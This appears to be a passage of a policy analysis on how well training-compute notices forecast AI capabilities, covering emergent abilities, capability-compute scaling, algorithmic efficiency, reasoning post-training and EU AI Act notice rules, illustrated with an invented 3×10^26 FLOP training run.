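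Someone with access to the training run can forecast capability better than someone who knows only the reported compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that uses copies of a model saved early in training to measure quantities that change more smoothly than test scores. It then extends their trend to about four times the compute used so far. In the invented case, an inspector with the saved copies could try such a forecast in mid-December, after four of the sixteen weeks. The office could not do this with the October notice alone.

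### The dispute over emergent abilities

The worst case for a forecaster is an ability that small models lack entirely and a larger one suddenly has. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

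In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and others replied that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the test. On an addition problem with a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it succeeds 17% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 59% of the time. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. With 100 questions, a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will usually score zero.

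Finer scoring makes some jumps disappear, but not all. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a limit to finer scoring in their later study of multiple-choice tests, from 2024. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to how much probability the model puts on each option, did not restore the link between performance and compute that the wrong options had weakened.

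The two sides disagree about how often finer tests of smaller models would reveal an approaching jump. Whichever side is right, the official can't tell from the total number of operations which ability is about to appear, and would still need test results from earlier models.

### From test scores to dangerous abilities

A forecast of overall performance would not show whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, and only one, Cybench, is devoted to cybersecurity. In a simple average of 38 tests, a model that improved only on Cybench, by 30 percentage points, would gain just 0.8 points.

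A general score carries some information about each domain, because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' single measure explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. The exceptions show where developers have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did better on a software-repair benchmark than its general score predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better. If a developer concentrated on a skill useful for cyberattacks, a forecast of its model's average score would probably miss the gain in that skill.

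Many dangerous tasks also consist of long chains of steps, so the arithmetic of the addition problem applies to them. If an intrusion requires 20 consecutive steps and allows no retries, a model that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 98% in 67%. A gain of a few points in reliability, which would look ordinary on most benchmarks, could therefore make success routine rather than occasional. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which makes success less sensitive to per-step reliability, but a forecaster would still need to know that reliability to estimate how often a model would succeed.

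### Mapping compute to a capability score

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also has the best current mapping from compute to overall capability. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 1,324 test results from 179 models to put model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. One unit is roughly the distance between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers and newer data.

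They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is the gain in capability for each one-unit increase in ln F, where F is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The intercept b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, a line fitted to all models attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that shared methods. They obtained 0.18 for Meta's first LLaMA models, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168, compared with 0.22 for the line fitted to all models.

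The table converts these values into capability gains. The last column compares the gain at the average k with the pace of the leading models, which have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

| Increase in compute | Gain at k = 0.12 | Gain at k = 0.168 | Gain at k = 0.20 | Equivalent progress at k = 0.168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 4 months |
| 10 times | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 8 months |
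| 100 times | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 17 months |

The estimates of k come from only three model families, all from one company, with four models in each. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Even the largest model in that family used only about an eighth of the hypothetical run's compute. The formula also assumes that k is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

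Individual models can be far from the line. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At the average k, GPT-5 should have scored 0.27 units lower than Grok 4, but it scored 0.14 higher. The mapping was wrong by 0.41 units, or about nine months of progress at the frontier.

### Whether a filter has to predict

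In a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She saw this as a reason to doubt compute thresholds altogether. In her view, setting a fixed threshold assumes that people can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

The later evidence supports much of this. In mathematics, the score that developers could reach with the same compute kept rising, and comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5 shows how much two models can differ even at the same date. But the limits that Zhang and colleagues found on four other benchmarks were fairly stable, so the relationship between compute and scores changes faster on some benchmarks than on others.

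Heim and Koessler answer such criticism by saying that a filter doesn't need to predict capability, because tests of the model follow. This is a good defence of using a threshold to decide which models to test. It doesn't justify using a notice as an early warning, though, because officials have to act on a warning before there is a finished model to test. Hooker's objection therefore still applies to early warning, where the value of a notice depends on how much it narrows the forecast.

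### The forecast for the invented notice

The developer's previous model used 10^26 FLOP, and the new run will use three times as much. Assume the previous model is public, was among the leaders when it came out, and has a capability score that an official can look up. At the average k, and with the same methods, the extra compute adds 0.18 units, or about 18% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

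Varying k between 0.12 and 0.20 gives a range of 0.13 to 0.22 units. Errors in the developer's two compute totals mean the true increase in compute could be anywhere from 1.6-fold to 5.6-fold, which widens the range to 0.06 to 0.34 units.

Ho and colleagues relate capability to a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. By their conversion, a gain of 0.18 units roughly doubles the time horizon. The wider range corresponds to a time horizon between 1.2 and 3.5 times as long.

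These estimates describe the average effect of compute, and a single model can be well above or below the average. If the forecast could be off in either direction by as much as it was for Grok 4 and GPT-5, the new model would score between 0.2 units below its predecessor and 0.6 above it. This rough range is based on one pair of models from different companies, so it probably overstates the uncertainty for two models from the same developer. A developer would also be unlikely to release a model worse than its last one, so an official could reasonably use an interval from no improvement to 0.6 units, with 0.18 as the estimate from compute alone.

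The trend among leading models predicts a gain of 0.55 over a year. The extra compute accounts for only a third of that, and the rest would have to come from better methods, which the notice doesn't describe. A gain of 0.55 is inside the interval, near the top, so the new model might fall short of the trend or keep up with it. The reported compute gives no reason to expect a jump.

The compute figure changes the forecast slightly. Training compute has typically grown about fourfold a year, which contributes about 0.23 units to a year's progress. A threefold increase contributes 0.05 less. The official should therefore expect a model about one month behind where the usual compute growth would have put it.

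The same formula gives the run size that would by itself point to a jump. Without unusually good methods, the developer would need about 26 times as much compute as normal growth would provide to put a model a full year ahead of the trend. For this developer, that means a notice of about 10^28 FLOP, or between 6×10^27 and 4×10^28 across the range of k. Completing a 10^28 FLOP run in sixteen weeks would take roughly 2.7 million chips of the kind in the invented notice, where the developer plans to use 78,000.

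## Correcting for algorithmic efficiency

A forecast from compute alone leaves out better methods and data, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Analysts allow for this by converting training compute into effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed with the methods of an earlier reference date:

effective compute = C × g^t

Effective compute is C × g^t, where C is the training compute, g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t is the number of years since the reference date. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 9×10^25 FLOP two years ago.

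Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on the MMLU exam. The essay puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at two to five times a year.

Better data may explain more of such gains than better algorithms do, and part of the gain comes from how researchers count compute. They usually count only the compute used to train the model itself, so a small model looks more efficient than it is if a larger model wrote some of its training text. The European Commission's rules also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so an official reading a European notice should use a slightly lower g than these studies suggest.

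### Estimating the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most cited estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers modified the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each training token counted for more each year, then found the yearly increases that best explained the models' prediction errors on standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year, which most people round to three. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. Epoch AI reports that updated data widened this range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

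The uncertainty arises partly because developers adopted better methods and bought more chips during the same years, which makes the effects hard to separate. The study also leaves out post-training and stops in 2023, so it is more useful for understanding past progress than for judging progress in 2026.

The later *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead of prediction error. Its formula is capability = k × ln(F) + b. Better methods raise b, and dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives ln g. The paper's main estimate of g was about 6 per year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which family of models was used to estimate k.

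A rough version of the calculation shows why the range is so wide. Leading models gain 0.55 units a year. If their compute grows fourfold a year, it contributes k × ln 4 of that gain, and better methods must supply the rest. With k = 0.168, g is 6.6. With k = 0.20 it is 3.9, and with k = 0.12 it is 24. A modest difference in the estimated effect of compute (k) therefore produces a sixfold difference in the estimated rate at which methods improve (g).

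The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implied that efficiency grew 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most implied nearly 60-fold.

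Estimates from individual lines ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had made their successors look efficient because their own training was unusually inefficient. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so they do not explain the result. His best guess, after considering other evidence, was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

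The target score also affects this kind of estimate, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explained for image recognition. Early models can reach an easy target with more compute alone, so better methods seem to have contributed little. They might never reach a hard target however much compute they use, which makes better methods seem responsible for almost all the progress.

Estimates of algorithmic progress from 2026 still differ. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on several of the earlier studies, offers a guess of a tenfold gain per year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 50 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites three sources that put the gain at three to four times a year, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mertens and colleagues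 found that the methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between two periods about twenty months apart, or about 3.5 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the cost of running models instead. The price of a given capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but once the paper removes the effect of cheaper hardware and other influences on price, the remaining gain is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training.

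### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 exists because the studies measure different things. Suppose a developer reaches a score with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another developer reaches the same score with 10^24. Analysts call this tenfold reduction catch-up progress, and they can observe it directly. Frontier progress is the extra capability that a leading developer gets from a year of improvements in methods, with compute held fixed. Measuring it would require training a model with this year's compute and last year's methods, which developers have little reason to do at full scale.

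Catch-up tends to be faster because the follower knows that the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that learning from the leader's model reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by more on narrow ones. The developer of the world's most capable model has no better model to learn from, so it can't reduce its compute this way.

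The *Rosetta Stone* paper leaves distilled models out of its main analysis to isolate what a model's own training run contributed. Scher calls this unprincipled, since in practice developers will use existing models to train new ones. Which estimate an official should use depends on who sent the notice. A company repeating last year's achievement benefits from catch-up, but the developer in the invented notice is trying to improve on a model that was among the leaders, so the lower estimates suit it better.

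Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. That is equivalent to algorithmic efficiency improving about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model was a reasoning model and wrote far more text for each answer, so it needed less training compute partly because it used more compute when answering.

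### Gains that depend on scale

The effective-compute formula assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the improvement was about the same at every size tested. The large exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of error, and one twenty-ninth to reach a lower level, which takes a larger run.

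Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to runs of about 10^22 FLOP and estimated that switching to the transformer made training 352 times as efficient. The later switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data improved efficiency by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain the researchers could explain between 2012 and 2023. The whole explained gain averages a factor of 2.1 a year, but a developer would have achieved it only by making its runs much larger over the same period. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might have been as little as twentyfold.

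This affects how an official should choose g. Some of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady flow of inventions may have come from using a few inventions at larger scale. The rate also depends on the older model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of sparse transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The developer in the invented notice almost certainly used a transformer last year too, so historical rates that include the switch from LSTMs could overstate the developer's gain.

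However, the experiments were small. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the large-scale figures depend on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or post-training, which may have helped small models most.

### Two calculations

The table applies three yearly rates of efficiency gain to two cases. In the first, a follower wants to match a result that took 10^25 FLOP three years earlier. The chip counts assume a sixteen-week run on the chips in the invented notice, at the same 40% utilisation. The second case, in the last column, compares the invented run with the developer's year-old model, which used 10^26 FLOP.

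| Yearly gain (g) | Compute to match a three-year-old 10^25 FLOP result | Chips for sixteen weeks | Effective compute of the invented run, relative to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 10^25 FLOP | 2,600 | 3 times |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 FLOP | 97 | 9 times |
| 6 | 4.6×10^22 FLOP | 12 | 18 times |
| 16 | 2.4×10^21 FLOP | 1 | 48 times |

A follower is catching up, so the higher rates are relevant, but sixteen-fold savings in compute every year for three years, or about 4,100-fold in total, are probably too much to expect. Ho and colleagues (2024) warned that their data contained no direct example of savings as large as their trend implied over many years, and they saw no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* says it would be surprising if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.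 The single chip in the last row is therefore closer to a limit than a forecast, but a small company could obtain a dozen chips or even a hundred.

For the invented run, 9 or 18 times is more plausible than 48, because 48 assumes a g of 16, which is a catch-up rate. Even so, the choice of g matters more than anything in the notice. Without the notice, the official would have assumed the usual fourfold growth in compute, and the notice lowered this to threefold, a change of a factor of 1.3. If both of the developer's totals could be off by 30%, the true ratio between the runs is uncertain by a factor of 3.5. *Rosetta Stone* gives a range for g from 2 to 50, which spans a factor of 25.

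### The corrected forecast

Effective compute can replace ordinary compute in the capability formula. With k = 0.168 and g = 6.6, the invented model should score about 0.50 units above its predecessor, compared with 0.18 from the extra compute alone. That is slightly less than the 0.55 units that leading models typically gain in a year.

This forecast varies less than the disputed estimates of g. The predicted gain is 0.52 with k = 0.12 and g = 24, and 0.49 with k = 0.20 and g = 3.9. The errors in k and g offset each other because both numbers come from the same trend. If an official took k from one study and g from another, the errors would no longer offset each other. Combining the average k with Scher's g of 16, for example, gives 0.65.

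Choosing g to fit the trend makes the forecasts steadier, but it also builds the trend into them. An official can use the correction to estimate what to expect if the developer's methods improved at the usual pace this year, but not to determine whether they did. The forecast would be 0.37 if the methods improved only threefold and 0.65 if they improved sixteenfold. This difference of 0.28 units is about six times as large as the 0.05 by which the reported compute moved the forecast.

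To put the new model a full year ahead of the trend, the developer would need methods about 230 times as efficient as last year's, which is far above the usual estimates of frontier progress. Smaller surprises are more likely, and the developer would have some idea of them before the run because it tests new methods on small models first. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that efficiency gains can grow with scale, a method that looks ordinary in a small trial could be much better in a run of 3×10^26 FLOP.

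### Leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. A leading developer gets more capability from the same compute, so its notice will understate how capable the new model will be. Other developers can reach older capabilities with less compute, and eventually they can do so in training runs that fall below the reporting threshold and require no notice.

Mertens and colleagues found the second effect much easier to see than the first. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after allowing for guessing, fell about 50-fold in roughly two years, from 1.3×10^23 FLOP to 2.5×10^21. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The scores are low and the models are small, trained with far less than the 10^25 FLOP that triggers a notice in Europe, but the declines show how quickly a capability can spread once someone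 has demonstrated it.

At the top of their rankings, compute mattered far more. GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period, used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the best in their first. They calculate that this increase alone could explain the entire improvement in scores. They probably overstate the contrast. They left out GPT-4, which was stronger than Llama 2 and came out in the same period, because OpenAI did not disclose its training compute. This omission makes the starting point too low and the growth in compute too large.

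Over the same period, the shared gain in efficiency was 11-fold on a mathematics benchmark and 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers concentrated on mathematics. An official worried about one dangerous skill would therefore need a separate g for that skill, and these studies include no such estimate for cyberattacks or biology.

### How a fixed threshold loses information

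When a threshold is new and only a few companies can reach it, a notice is news in itself. As compute grows, reaching the threshold becomes ordinary. If every developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute passes any given threshold about twenty months after the leader, and one with a hundredth about forty months after.

This is already happening in Europe. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. If the largest training run used 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and compute continues to grow fourfold a year, the largest run in 2028 will be about 640 times the threshold, and a model that barely triggers a notice will be far from the frontier.

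If two notices in twenty concern a jump, the share is one in ten, but it falls to one in fifty if there are a hundred notices and still only two concern a jump. Officials could recover some of the lost information by sorting the notices by training compute, if each notice gives the total, as European ones must.

Governments can raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites advice by Erben and colleagues to move the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but has no formula for updating it automatically. When Bertuzzi wrote, experts and several EU governments had asked for an update, and the Commission had not committed to one. A law could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of notices steadier.

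*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues instead that thresholds meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models have to fall if developers can build such models with less compute each year. The paper adds that training runs may eventually become small enough for clusters that nobody monitors, and thresholds would then stop working.

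The two proposals serve different purposes, and a single threshold could not serve both. To stay at the same fraction of the largest run's compute, the European threshold would have to rise from 10^25 to 6.4×10^26 FLOP over three years. To keep covering the same level of capability, it would have to fall to 3.7×10^23 FLOP over the same period, even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year. The higher threshold would then be about 1,700 times the lower one.

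Raising the threshold makes sense for early warning of the most capable models because it removes notices about runs that have become routine. But it also shortens the time before followers can match those models without triggering a notice. Suppose a 10^26 FLOP model shows a dangerous new ability. If the threshold stayed at 10^25, a follower would need about 25 months to match the model without triggering a notice if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, 15 months if it grew sixfold, and ten months if it grew sixteenfold. If the threshold were 10^26, a follower could do so after even a slight improvement in methods.

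A relative threshold has the same weakness, because it depends only on the size of the largest run and not on what developers get from their compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. In a year like that, a threshold tied to the largest run would barely move, and the notices would look much like the previous year's even though the models had become more capable.

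## Correcting for post-training

A training-compute notice mostly describes pre-training, but developers can improve a model a great deal afterward. Since late 2024, much of that improvement has come from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. At first, reasoning training used so little compute that it barely changed the totals developers would report.

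### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training needs problems with answers that software can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the software marks each one right or wrong. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the successful attempts more likely, and repeats the process with more problems. Some developers first train the model on written examples of good reasoning, as OpenAI did for its reasoning model o1, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

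Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates the compute used in a small post-training run for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. In each of 90 rounds, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 problems, or about 46,000 attempts in total. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the model wrote about 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that comes to roughly 4×10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pre-training. However, Microsoft had already trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so some of its reasoning ability came from a stronger model.

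Reasoning training can achieve a lot with little compute because the base model has already learned facts and methods in pre-training. The training makes the model use successful methods more often, so it needs a strong base model. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, eight attempts will include at least one success 57% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, eight attempts will include a success less than 0.1% of the time, and the developer will have almost nothing to reinforce.

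These gains took little extra compute because post-training started from a low level. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Tripling post-training compute from that level adds only 2% to the total, while tripling pre-training compute almost triples it. Epoch AI estimates that with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

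### OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o

Epoch AI compared o1, at its high-effort setting, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

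If OpenAI had spent that 10% on more pre-training, the capability formula from the *Rosetta Stone* paper predicts a gain of 0.016 units, or about eleven days of progress at the frontier. This fits Epoch AI's judgement that the scores would barely have changed.

The test scores are measurements, but the compute comparison relies on guesses that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The conclusion would hold even if the second guess were far too low. If o1's reasoning training had used half as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, the same amount of additional pre-training would have produced only about six weeks of progress. An error in the first guess would matter more, because some of the gain might then have come from a base model with better pre-training. Part of the gain also came from o1 thinking longer about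 each question.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. It still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

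Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training techniques, which it estimates let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of old-style post-training performs as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

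OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because post-training requires many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI also needed more high-quality training problems, and Anthropic's models were already better at coding than OpenAI's. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outside reconstruction, because OpenAI has not published the compute figures.

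GPT-4.5 was roughly as capable as expected from its compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a post in tmychow's personal newsletter, used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, was on or above that trend. The compute figures would have misled an official only when comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. OpenAI had trained the two models differently, so a ranking by compute would have put GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

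Developing GPT-5 probably used more compute than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A European notice would not reflect most of that increase, because the Commission excludes experiments whose only product is what people learn from them.

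In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would reverse the decline and probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was adding chips and Epoch AI expected post-training to become too large to expand cheaply. It warned that a shortage of good data or training problems could prevent this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives it the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The entry doesn't include the model's training compute, so the forecast remains unconfirmed.

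### How fast reasoning compute can grow

OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and, according to an OpenAI chart, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI infers that the chart shows only reasoning training. An early version of o1 on the same chart used 10,000 times less compute than o3 but scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total compute would be unlikely to do that well.

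Epoch AI estimates that reasoning compute grows about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning compute can't keep growing that fast. If reasoning training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pre-training grows fourfold a year, the two would be equal after about ten months. From then on, reasoning training could grow only about as fast as the developer's total training compute. Epoch AI expected this slowdown by 2026, although a shortage of suitable problems could slow the growth earlier.

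Public evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether leading developers have reached that point. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that AI companies are concentrating on reinforcement learning and credit it with major gains, but their summary gives no share of compute. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pre-training the base model. The post claims that the same is true at leading AI companies, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

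Reasoning training also takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. The chips spend much of that time generating attempts at problems, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints, a developer that divided its FLOP equally between the two would use two-thirds of its chip time for reinforcement learning.

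### Whether the total becomes informative again

As reasoning training grows, expanding it further has a larger effect on total compute. The table shows how much the total rises if the developer expands reasoning training and leaves pre-training unchanged.

| Reasoning compute relative to pre-training | Rise in total if reasoning compute triples | Rise in total if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
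| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 450% |

When post-training accounts for 1% of training compute, a tenfold expansion of it raises the total by about 9%, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows in a reported total. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, the same expansion makes the total 5.5 times as large, and an official who received an updated total would notice the change.

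Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives another reason to expect large reasoning runs. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, Ord estimates that increasing reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold typically improves performance as much as increasing inference compute 100-fold. He thinks the early gains were feasible only because developers started with so little reinforcement-learning compute.

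One cause may be how little a model learns from each attempt at a task. In pre-training, every token provides feedback on a prediction. In reinforcement learning, a task marked only as passed or failed provides at most one bit of information, and an attempt at a hard task may take more than a million tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training. This estimate is consistent with the large gains from o1, because a little information about which methods solve a problem can be more useful than a lot of information about ordinary text. But it suggests that repeating those gains on longer tasks will be expensive for developers.

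Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that Ord's estimate rests on limited data and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It also says this training can teach a model to do tasks that it could not have done before with any amount of thinking. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen steadily since the first reasoning models appeared, so there is no sign yet of a slowdown. If efficiency keeps improving, developers could make further gains without a visible rise in compute.

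The total will therefore probably become a better indicator of an unusually large reasoning run, but not of what the run will achieve. A model with 6×10^26 FLOP of pre-training would have the same total as one with 3×10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 3×10^26 FLOP of reasoning training. Researchers have no established formula for comparing the two models.

The law also has to count post-training compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo doubted that the EU's term "cumulative" training compute would cover the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators stretched its meaning. The Commission's guidelines, published that July, largely addressed this concern by counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they did not require developers to report more often.

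### Updates after the first notice

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. Anything the original developer later does to the model, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model. The guidelines currently require a notice only when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or when another company heavily modifies a model with high-impact capabilities. A developer that has already notified the Commission about a model can therefore add reasoning training months later without sending another notice. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and had already notified the Commission about GPT-4o under these rules, o1 would not have required another notice.

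Developers that have persuaded the Commission that their model poses no systemic risk are an exception, because they must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A developer that accepted the systemic-risk classification from the start has no equivalent duty, even though its model is more likely to be among the most capable.

The Commission can learn about an update in other ways. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess those risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including before key decisions. They must also keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers the training process and computational resources. An official could therefore get the new compute figure by asking, but would need to know when to ask.

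The American proposal would have made this easier, because its quarterly follow-up filings would have given officials regular occasions to ask about later training.

Different European rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model was classified as having systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission about the modified one. Its other duties cover only its changes. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

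For the invented model, with 3×10^26 FLOP, another company could use up to 10^26 FLOP before reaching the limit. If the company neither knew nor could estimate the original figure, the limit would be a third of the general European threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The same modification could therefore require a notice from a company that lacked the original figure but not from one that had it.

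Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra shows how much a company can change a model with far less than a third of the compute used to train the original. Nvidia built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4×10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement-learning stage used about 1.5×10^23 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of the limit under the one-third rule. The finished model's benchmark scores were comparable to o1's. Nvidia also trained it on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning was not the only source of the improvement.

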